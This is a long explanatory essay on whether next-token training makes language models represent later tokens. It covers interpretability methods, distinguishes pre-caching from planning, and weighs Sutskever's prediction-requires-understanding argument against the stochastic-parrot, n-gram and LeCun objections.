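# Does next-token prediction make language models represent later tokens?

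## Next-token prediction and four things "representing later tokens" can mean

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on one task, predicting the next token from the text before it. Tokens may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed list of them called its vocabulary. To write, the model repeats this prediction, each time with one more token added to the end of the text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained further after this.

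Next-token prediction trains a model to predict one token at a time, but researchers often find information about later words inside trained models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well requires a model of whatever produced the text. Sceptics reply that statistical patterns in text are enough. The two sides are partly arguing about different claims, because "the model represents later tokens" can mean at least four things, and "next-token prediction forces it to" can mean at least three.

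### The loss

Training needs a number that says how bad a prediction was. For each token in a text, take the probability the model gave to that token after seeing all the earlier ones, and take minus its logarithm. The next-token loss is the average over the text:

loss = average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

Suppose the text is "The dog barked" and some model gives these probabilities (the logarithms are natural ones):

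| Earlier tokens | Next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| The | dog | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The dog | barked | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The three losses add up to about 4.6, so the average is about 1.5. If training raises the probability of "barked" from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls to 0.11 and the average to about 1.3. The average over a large body of text cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A model reaches the lowest possible average loss when its probabilities match how often each token follows each beginning.

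Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.01, the probability of the whole text under this model, and −log 0.01 is again 4.6. So lowering a model's next-token loss also raises the probability it gives to whole texts. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this follows from the chain rule of probability, by which any distribution over sequences, however much long-range structure it has, is a product of next-token probabilities. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore produce any kind of text, but the chain rule doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

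During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. If the model above gave "cat" a higher probability than "dog", it would still have to predict the third token from "The dog". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a short French sentence. The input is a start marker followed by "Ils", "regardent" and a full stop, and the target is the same sequence shifted by one place, ending in an end marker. After training, the model has no true text to follow and must continue from its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress the distinction between these two situations because a model can go wrong while writing even though it learned to predict well, and it can also fail to learn to predict well in the first place.

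### Hidden states and attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the design as a running sum. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

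new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can read, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the hidden state. In a language model, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

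The hidden states at "dog" therefore have two uses. The one at the final layer gives the prediction for "barked". Those at earlier layers also supply keys and values to every later position, so the loss on a token ten places later depends partly on what the model computed at "dog". Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total loss, so it can change the computation at "dog" because the change helps ten tokens later. Teacher forcing fixes which tokens go into the model, but it doesn't stop the loss on a later token from changing the hidden states at earlier ones.

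### How researchers look inside

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. To look for future tokens, they collect hidden states from many texts, label each with the token that came, say, three places later, and test whether the probe can predict the label on new texts. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the language model uses it, and a probe with enough capacity may compute the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the common view that a linear probe is safer than a complex one for this reason. Failure is ambiguous too, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

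To find out what information a model uses, researchers intervene by changing a hidden state while the model runs and observing the output. If a probe reads a property along a direction w, erasure removes what the probe was reading by subtracting the hidden state's component along w. If the model then does worse, the information mattered. It may have mattered even if nothing changes, because a model can hold the same information in more than one place. Activation patching replaces a hidden state in a run on one prompt with the corresponding hidden state from a run on another prompt. Steering adds a chosen direction, scaled up or down, to the hidden state. Researchers often compute this direction by taking the average hidden state over texts that have some property and subtracting the average over texts that lack it.

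A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions in the hidden states that each stand for one recognisable property, such as "rhymes with -ight". A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features automatically. It rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary, and its training penalises both poor reconstruction and heavy use of the dictionary. A transcoder works similarly, but it reads the input of an MLP and reproduces the MLP's output through a few active features. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features each on Qwen-3, a family of open models. They labelled each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the vocabulary items it makes more likely, then tested the label by setting the feature to zero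 or to several times its usual strength.

These tools are imperfect. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of its features. In one experiment on an 18-layer model, replacing every MLP with transcoder reconstructions left the model's top prediction unchanged on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the replacement match the original model exactly on a single prompt by adding correction terms and holding the attention weights fixed. A labelled feature is best treated as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it.

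### Four claims

Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". For the hidden states at "Texas", the next token is "is" and the later token is "Austin".

The weakest claim is that information about later tokens can be decoded from a hidden state. For example, a probe at "Texas" can predict "Austin". This claim is only about correlation between hidden states and later text.

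A stronger claim is that the model computes something about Austin at "Texas" because doing so lowered the loss on the later token during training. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this pre-caching. Under their rival explanation, breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. Pre-caching looks plausible in the Texas case because the city's name is not much use for predicting "is". In ordinary text, the two are hard to tell apart by inspection. To separate them, Wu and colleagues compare a normally trained model with one that undergoes myopic training, in which the loss at a later token cannot adjust the hidden states of earlier positions.

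Forward planning occurs if an internal representation of "Austin" at the token "Texas" causes the model to write "Austin" later, so that erasing the representation stops the model from writing it.

Backward planning also requires the same representation to shape the words in between so that the later word fits. In the Texas example, the Austin representation would have to help cause "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this is unlikely, and they are surely right, because predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. Forward planning could therefore occur in this sentence without backward planning.

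Hanna and Ameisen reserve the term "latent planning" for models that do both. The formal definition in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) is similar in that steering against a feature for a future word should change the tokens before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the same term more loosely, for internal representations of future outputs that causally affect generation. Because the definitions differ, two papers can reach different conclusions about whether a model "plans" even when they agree on everything it does.

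The four claims rise in strength, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, because pre-caching is about how training shaped the model and the two kinds of planning are about how the trained model works. Suppose a model is completing "Someone who handles financial records is" and already represents "accountant". That helps it choose "an" over "a" as the next token, so the loss on that token rewards representing "accountant". Backward planning could therefore arise without any training signal from "accountant" itself, and evidence for it would not be evidence for pre-caching.

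### A model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6

Decodability can also hold without any of the other three. Hanna and Ameisen describe a hypothetical model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on the model's hidden state at "4" to predict the token three places later will soon be right every time, because that token is always 10. For this to work, the hidden state only has to encode that the current token is 4.

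None of the other claims follows. The loss on "10" need not have contributed anything to the hidden state at "4", since the probe would give the same result on a model trained only to get from each number to the next. The model also doesn't need an internal "10" to write 10 later, because it can write 10 based on the 8 it has just written. Scrambling the hidden state at "4" could still change the later numbers, simply by making the model write something other than 6. An experimenter can control for this by putting the 6 back by hand. If each step depends only on the number before it, the model will then still write 8 and 10. And it does not write 6 and 8 in order to prepare for 10.

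Real text is less regular than this, but there too, information that a probe can read can have little effect on what the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. From the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four common animals the model was going to write. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B, close to 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models, and below 0.5 for the others. They then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information there determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change at all.

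This is good evidence that the hidden states at that position do not determine the animal. It is weaker evidence that nothing in the prompt does, because the model could still attend to the earlier positions, which the experimenters had not changed. *Where's the Plan?* reports a similar gap in rhyming verse, where most of the models it tests carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break but do not rely on it there.

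### Three senses of "forces"

The claim that next-token prediction "forces" a model to represent the future is also ambiguous. It may mean that no model could reach the lowest possible loss without doing so. That is a mathematical claim about an ideal predictor, so a proof could settle it without training a network. The theory of belief states, which are summaries of the past that suffice to predict the whole future of a process, is relevant to this claim.

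Or they may mean that training rewards representing later tokens. This is possible in a transformer because the loss on later tokens can reshape earlier hidden states. But the reward may be small or outweighed by something else. A hidden state has limited room and each layer does a limited amount of computation, so preparing for later tokens may compete with predicting the next one.

The third meaning is simply that trained models in fact have the representation, which only experiments on actual models can show.

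Either of these can be true without the other. The chain rule guarantees that an ideal next-token predictor exists even for tasks where an early token depends on a later one, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate predictor on such tasks. If so, training can fail to produce something the optimum needs. Conversely, the later tokens of the model that counts in twos are perfectly decodable, although its training need not have rewarded looking past the next number. An argument that starts from perfect prediction therefore supports only the first sense until someone shows that training gets close enough to perfect prediction for the argument to apply. Even then, we still have to ask which of the four claims the argument concerns.

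## Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding

Sutskever made his argument in two interviews in March 2023, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. One was with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suggested that a model trained to predict human writing might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that led to it. He granted that this is statistics, but argued that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them. He thought that a model could use next-token prediction to deduce the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote the text, and that it could then guess what someone wiser than any of them would do, even if no such person exists.

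The other interview was with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA. Sutskever and Huang recorded it the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023). *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (Thompson, 2023) gives an edited transcript. Sutskever said that GPT-4 predicts the next word more accurately than its predecessor and therefore understands text better. To explain why, he described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and begins "that person's name is". The task is to predict the next word. Sutskever said that as a model gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text keeps increasing. He called text a projection of the world, and said that a network trained on it learns a representation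 of the process that produced the text.

In this argument, compressing a text means using a model's predictions to store it in fewer bits. A token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so lower loss means shorter files. "The dog barked", which had a probability of 0.01 in the earlier example, would take about 6.6 bits. Sutskever told Huang that compressing data really well must "extract all the hidden secrets" in it, and that an experiment from before GPT-1 had encouraged OpenAI to believe this. OpenAI researchers had trained a small LSTM, an older type of network, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that once it predicted well enough, one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable.

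Sutskever was speaking informally. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Facts that a text does not state on its surface determine some of its tokens.
2. A model needs information about those facts to reach low loss on those tokens.
3. Training gets the loss low enough for this to matter.
4. The cheapest way for a network to get there is to model the process that produced the text.

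If all four hold, trained models represent the process that produced their text. It doesn't follow that they represent later tokens. A model could work out the culprit at the last position, using all the text before it, without having represented the culprit's name in any hidden state in the earlier chapters.

Information about the cause of one token is sometimes also information about later tokens. A reviewer who hated a toaster in the first sentence will probably still hate it in the fifth, so a neuron that tracks the reviewer's opinion also helps to predict later words. A probe could then decode something about later tokens simply because the opinion persists, even though the network has not prepared for them.

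### Clues and genre habits

Unstated facts clearly determine some tokens. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, credits Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Yudkowsky's examples are more extreme than a detective novel. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Each product determines the primes that follow, but a model would have to factor it to predict them, whereas whoever wrote the list only had to multiply. The results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the laboratory, which even the scientists may have been unable to predict. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

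It is less clear that low loss on such tokens requires the hidden facts. Suppose a detective novel has six suspects and 100,000 tokens. One model spreads its probability evenly over the suspects. Another has picked up the habits of the genre, for example that the first person the police arrest is usually innocent, and gives the right name a probability of 0.5. A third follows the clues and reaches 0.9. The numbers are invented, but they show how the loss behaves:

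| How the model predicts the name | Probability of the right name | Loss on the name | Saving in the novel's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.17 | 1.79 | none |
| Genre habits | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.000011 |
| Following the clues | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.000017 |

Genre conventions alone give about two-thirds of the saving. A model may not even need them for a famous novel, because reviews and plot summaries in its training data may name the culprit.

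A defender of the argument can point out that such shortcuts have limits. Novelists know the genre's conventions and break them, and a model that confidently picks the wrong suspect has a very high loss on the name. A model would presumably have to follow the clues to average 0.9 on novels it has never seen.

The defender can also say that genre habits are part of the process that produced the text. A novelist invented the murder and tried to surprise people who had read other detective novels, so a model that has picked this up has learned something true about how the book was written. I think this reply works, but it weakens the conclusion, because a "representation of the process that produced the text" could now be a detailed account of who was where on the night of the murder, or just the observation that the butler is too obvious a culprit.

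### One name among a hundred thousand tokens

The last column of the table is a problem for the premise that training gets the loss low enough. Even the model that follows the clues lowers the novel's average loss by only 0.000017. If the average was 2, that is about one part in 120,000, too small to notice on a training curve.

A model can learn a skill that lowers the average loss only slightly, because training responds to the loss at each position, and a loss of 1.79 on the name counts for as much as the same loss on any other word. Keeping track of who knows what, and who is lying, also helps to predict dialogue, court reports and history books. If the loss on one token in every thousand across all text fell by as much as the loss on the culprit's name, the average loss would fall by 0.0017, a hundred times more than in the single novel.

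*Scaling laws* are the regular falls in loss as developers add data, parameters and computing power. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes them to natural datasets, which contain ever rarer features in a power-law pattern. On this account, larger models should learn rarer things, perhaps including how to solve fictional murders, but it doesn't specify how large a model would have to be to do that.

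A language model might have to be impossibly large to predict text well enough to require understanding. *larger language models may disappoint you* considers the possibility that most of the abilities people associate with general intelligence appear only when the loss is very close to the entropy of text, the part that no predictor can remove. Differences in loss there would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise without vastly larger test sets. Even then, enthusiasts for scale answered that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2.

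Sutskever sometimes states the argument in terms of a threshold and sometimes as a matter of degree. He spoke to Patel about predicting the next token "well enough", a threshold that real models may never reach. He told Huang that more accurate prediction gives a higher-resolution picture of the world. This second version doesn't require near-perfect prediction, but it does require improvements in loss to come from a better picture of the world, and some may come from memorising more plot summaries.

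Readers raised the same difficulty in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One agreed that a nearly perfect text predictor would have to be very smart, but saw no reason to think that these architectures could become one with a realistic size and amount of data. Another objected that knowing what the loss function would ideally favour tells you very little about what the trained system will do. Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting a narrower claim, that models trained to imitate human text can't acquire abilities that humans lack. His argument rebuts that claim, because better prediction keeps lowering the loss beyond the human level. But training can still fail to produce an ability that would lower the loss, as it does on tasks that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe.

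A human reader can stop before the last line and think for an hour, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers at each position, and in ordinary training on a novel it can't write out its reasoning before predicting the name. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that models were bad at multi-step reasoning done internally but quite good when they could write out the steps. A model that solved the crime would therefore probably have done much of the reasoning at earlier positions, while processing the clues. Those earlier computations could be pre-caching, if the loss on the name had shaped them, but keeping track of the suspects also helps the model predict the very next words.

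### What Sutskever said in 2025

In a second interview in November 2025, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever still described the training data as the world projected by people onto text. But he said models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make. He gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

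If a model's low loss came mainly from understanding what produces text, the model should do fairly well in situations that its training data rarely covers, since the same people and the same world are behind those too. Poor generalisation suggests that much of the low loss comes from having seen so much text. Models may not yet predict "well enough" in the sense Sutskever meant in 2023, and his doubts about scale suggest that more of the same training won't soon change that. Or a model may be able to predict ordinary text very well with less understanding than he supposed.

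He did not draw either conclusion, and his examples don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, because developers had also trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. One possible explanation he suggested for the coding failures was that this later training had made the models too narrowly focused. He also said it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its next-token training data, so a given mistake may just reflect a chance gap in that data.

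### Memorising sums or learning to add

A model might reach very low loss without modelling the process behind the text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the objective requires a model to preserve all the predictively useful information in the data, but lets it use memorised material and surface correlations. Sutskever's argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why modelling the process would be more efficient than relying on these.

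Gwern (2020) writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks are "lazy": they learn memorised fragments and superficial features first, because these are the easiest to represent. A network could probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising takes less space on a small dataset. But internet text contains far more sums than that, and a table that covered them all would be enormous. With enough examples, learning to add becomes the simplest way to predict the sums correctly.

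This argument works well for addition, where one short rule covers an unlimited number of cases. It is less convincing for detective novels, because there are far fewer of them, each has its own plot, and no short rule identifies the culprit. A network might learn to track alibis, because that helps with many kinds of text, and still predict the culprit's name from genre conventions.

Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue, because information about the visible world slowly leaks into text. This is some evidence that they learn about the world that the text describes. But people also write about reddish oranges and orangey reds, so a network could learn the similarity from which words occur together.

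Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with the brain. According to predictive coding theory, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, which organises it into a world-model. If the theory is right, learning by prediction can produce a model of the world. That doesn't show that building one is the easiest way for a transformer to predict text. If people generalise as much better than language models as Sutskever says, brains and language models may have learned rather different things.

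### From the writer's thoughts to the writer's next words

To reach later tokens, the argument needs a further premise:

5. Writers choose words with later words in mind.

If writers plan ahead, each word depends partly on a plan for the words that follow, and predicting the word well means inferring something about that plan. The detective novel illustrates this, though Sutskever didn't use it that way. Suppose the novelist put muddy boots in the hall in chapter three because the last page reveals that the gardener is the murderer. She may even have added the boots after finishing the book. A model that has already inferred that the gardener is probably the murderer can predict the words of chapter three slightly better.

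Yudkowsky comes close to this premise. He writes that training pushes GPT-4 to model what the writer was thinking, to give as much probability as possible to the writer's true next word. He adds that people craft some texts over hours or days, while the model has to predict them on the fly. He doesn't explicitly connect the writer's thoughts to their later words, but *Anticipation in LLMs*, a post that examines GPT-3 and GPT-4, does so. It argues that people usually have a rough idea of what they want to express before they start typing, and their words follow that plan, so a model that is very good at predicting those words might need to think ahead too.

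As in the "accountant" example, the benefit comes from predicting the immediate next token, here "boots", so the argument does not support pre-caching. It also does not show that a model plans its own writing. A model might predict where a writer is heading, assign some probability to several possible next words, and make a new prediction after each word it writes. *Anticipation in LLMs* likewise notes that a model can anticipate later text without having any tendency to produce it.

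According to the post, thinking ahead probably would not reduce the loss much, because most sentences can continue in a vast number of ways and working out a few of them tells a model little about the probability of each next word. The post lists poetry, programs and proofs as possible exceptions, since their later text constrains the earlier text more tightly. But a model can benefit without working out whole continuations. It may only need to infer that a letter is building up to a resignation, which makes some words more likely long before the resignation itself.

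The post also describes tests of whether GPT-4 thinks ahead. In one, f squares a number, g adds 2 and h multiplies by 3, and the model had to combine them to turn 4 into 50. The answer is g(h(f(4))), since squaring 4 gives 16, tripling that gives 48, and adding 2 gives 50. The function written first is applied last, so the model needs the whole solution before it writes the first letter. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(4))), which is 196, and it calculated that value correctly when asked. It also reliably failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", apparently because it treated "saw" as a verb and then had no way to finish the sentence.

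These failures suggest that GPT-4 did not search for a complete answer before starting to write. They are weaker evidence about ordinary prose, which is far more common in the training data than puzzles like these and might require only a vague idea of what comes later. GPT-4 could also find the right combination of functions when prompted to try several before answering.

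## The view that patterns in text are enough

Sutskever called text a projection of the world, and thought a network could work back from the projection to whatever produced it. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) also describe text as a projection, but of what people intend to communicate. They argue that a system given only the text cannot recover those intentions.

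Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use it to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. The intention concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants opened. A language model's training data contains many expressions but no intentions, so they argue that a model could not learn the pairs from any amount of it.

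Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with actual bears or sticks.

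Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give usable advice on such questions. This doesn't directly refute the argument, because developers train these assistants on more than next-token prediction, and often on images as well. But it gives a reason to question Bender and Koller's claim that, without meaning, the octopus could only keep up the pretence by memorising infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. A network can instead learn rules that cover messages it has never seen, as with addition.

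They also concede that text can contain some information about things outside it. For example, Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should produce. A learner able to recognise these tests could learn something about what the programs do.

Bender and Koller's argument has little bearing on whether models represent later tokens, because later tokens are also form. A model that represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" has connected one expression with another, which is what they expect a model trained on text to do. They also allow that such a model could learn representations of sentence structure from form alone.

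### A strong claim and a weak one

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) go further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, denying that a language model's text rests on any model of the world or of the reader's mind. They describe the model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender (2026) still holds this view in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, retelling the octopus story and concluding that a learner given only form learns only patterns in form.

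"Only patterns" could mean two different things. The strong claim is that counts of short word sequences, or lookups of similar passages, account for a model's predictions. The stitching metaphor suggests something like this, but Bender, Gebru and colleagues don't quite say it. They distinguish transformers from older models that predict each word from the previous few, usually five or fewer, and note that transformers use much longer stretches of text. The octopus also does more than count. It treats mangos and coconuts as similar because the words occur in similar contexts. The strong claim better fits casual descriptions of language models as autocomplete.

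The weak claim is that a model learns from text to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the earlier ones, whatever it computes internally to do so. This is true of every next-token predictor, including a perfect one, so it is compatible with the model representing later tokens while computing its prediction.

Take the earlier example "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose for simplicity that an article and one of three nouns must follow. A model could estimate directly that "an" has a probability of 0.6. Or it could first estimate the noun:

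| Noun | Probability | Article |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.5 | an |
| auditor | 0.1 | an |
| bookkeeper | 0.4 | a |

The first two rows also add up to 0.6 for "an". The weak claim is true of both models, which have learned the same conditional distribution for the next token, but only the second represents the noun before writing the article.

### How far short word counts go

The strong claim can be tested. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the next token by counting n-grams. To get the probability of "barked" after "the dog", it divides the count of "the dog barked" in the training data by the count of "the dog".

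Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, measured how closely rules of this kind match a transformer's predictions. He trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and examined its predictions on 100 stories left out of training. His rules use up to seven of the most recent tokens. Each rule keeps some of these tokens and may ignore others or replace them with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule with a wildcard in place of "tired" also counts what follows "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". For each prediction, Nguyen found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the two had the same top choice. His baseline was a single rule that always uses the longest run of recent tokens found in the training data.

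The table gives the percentage of tokens on which they agreed:

| Rules available | Up to 1 token | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 5 tokens | Up to 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Best rule that keeps all of the most recent tokens | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Best rule that may also ignore tokens | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |

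With a different measure of closeness, the best figure rises to 79%. On Wikipedia, with a larger model, it was 68%.

These numbers are high for such simple rules, but only the fixed rule is a real alternative to the transformer, because anyone could use it without running the transformer first. For the other rows, Nguyen chooses a rule after seeing the model's answer, from as many as 378 in the last cell. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description of the predictions, not an explanation. An explanation would have to specify in advance which rule applies.

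Early in training, the model's predictions moved closer to the rules. Later they moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context, but kept moving closer to those that use six or seven. Counts of very short sequences therefore describe a partly trained model better than a fully trained one.

Looking up passages in the training data doesn't explain a model's predictions much better. Nguyen also gave transformers sequences of seven tokens that occur only once in the training data. A model that looked up the passage would predict the token that came next there. The transformers' predictions were sometimes close to this, but sometimes had almost no overlap with it.

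If transformers worked by counting, they should be good at learning languages that consist only of n-gram statistics. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) tested this on artificial languages. Earlier work had proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, but trained transformers did worse than methods based on counting when the probabilities of the next symbol were arbitrary. This suggests that counting is not what transformers do best, though a result from artificial languages is weak evidence about how they process English.

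Nguyen himself thinks that current models go well beyond n-gram rules. His example is a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, where the word a line has to rhyme with is usually more than seven tokens back. Such cases barely affect an average over all tokens, just as the culprit's name hardly affects the average loss on a detective novel. The strong claim could therefore be nearly right about most tokens and still be wrong about those that matter most to whether models represent later tokens.

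### Errors that follow probability

The errors that models make are also evidence. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that we should understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve, predicting the next word of internet text. They predicted that models would do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

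One task in "Embers of Autoregression" was to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" The procedure is the same for every message. The answers included sentences from a news site and less probable versions of them, made by replacing some words with less likely ones and then shuffling the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly but only 13% of the least probable. When the task was to reverse a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% for the most probable answers to 53% for the least probable.

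The type of cipher mattered as well. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. In one example with a shift of 12, the right answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of the answer's probability with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

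Suppose a model has partly learned the cipher, and the coded message favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 900 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 10,000 times more probable as ordinary text, the model will still rate it about 11 times more probable overall. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give the wrong sentence zero probability, however common it was as ordinary text, because it could not have produced the message.

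Later training has reduced these errors without removing the pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports the same kind of test on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable ones.

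These results count against the idea that models simply carry out the procedure in the prompt, but they don't support the strong claim. GPT-4 correctly reversed lists of shuffled words 53% of the time. No table of short word sequences could reverse such a list, because the next word depends on a position in the list, not on which words usually go together. McCoy and colleagues make only the weak claim, and add useful predictions about behaviour. They say that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them, and they explicitly avoid claiming that a model computes the two terms in Bayes' rule internally.

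Some errors that language models make depend on the order of the training text. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models on artificial pairs of keys and values. Models trained with the usual next-token objective recalled the value from the key 100% of the time, but the key from the value 0% of the time. Someone who had learned a fact about the pair could presumably use it in both directions, so this result favours the sceptics over Sutskever. But it isn't evidence against representing later tokens, which only requires getting from earlier text to later text, as these models did perfectly.

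### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models don't plan, because they produce tokens one at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each, and never search through possible answers before choosing one. He would rather build systems that use a model of the world to work out an answer before putting it into words.

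He also argues that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of introducing a mistake that the answer can't recover from, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.01, this is about 37% after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500. The argument assumes that the risk is the same at every token and that mistakes are permanent. The second assumption is too strong, because models that write out their reasoning can sometimes correct their mistakes.

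The formula doesn't describe what is in the hidden states. A model could represent its whole answer before writing the first word and still have a 1% chance of making an error at each step. LeCun's complaint that models don't plan is more relevant, and others share it. As McCoy and colleagues point out, even *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an enthusiastic 2023 paper on GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues, attributed failures of planning in arithmetic and writing to next-word prediction. Such failures, like GPT-4's wrong answer to the function puzzle, show that a model didn't plan well enough for a particular task, but not that it never represents a later word. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task, on which next-token training fails to teach the correct first step, supports LeCun better than the formula does.

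If LeCun means that models don't search through complete answers, finding a representation of one later word would not prove him wrong. But a single clear case of backward planning would prove him wrong if he means that nothing about a later word guides the choice of the current one.

### What the hidden states should contain

If the strong claim is right, a hidden state needs to hold little more than the last few tokens and the statistics that go with them. A probe could still predict some later tokens from it, but should do no better than a predictor that sees only those few tokens. Myopic training, which stops the loss on later tokens from shaping earlier hidden states, should barely reduce the model's performance. Adding a direction for a word to the hidden state should not lead the model to write that word several tokens later, with suitable words in between.

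The weak claim implies neither this nor the opposite. So saying that the model is "only" predicting the next token doesn't contradict the results of an experiment on hidden states.

A better reply from defenders of the pattern view is that a probe may succeed because the text is predictable, even if the model has prepared nothing. The model that counts in twos is an example.

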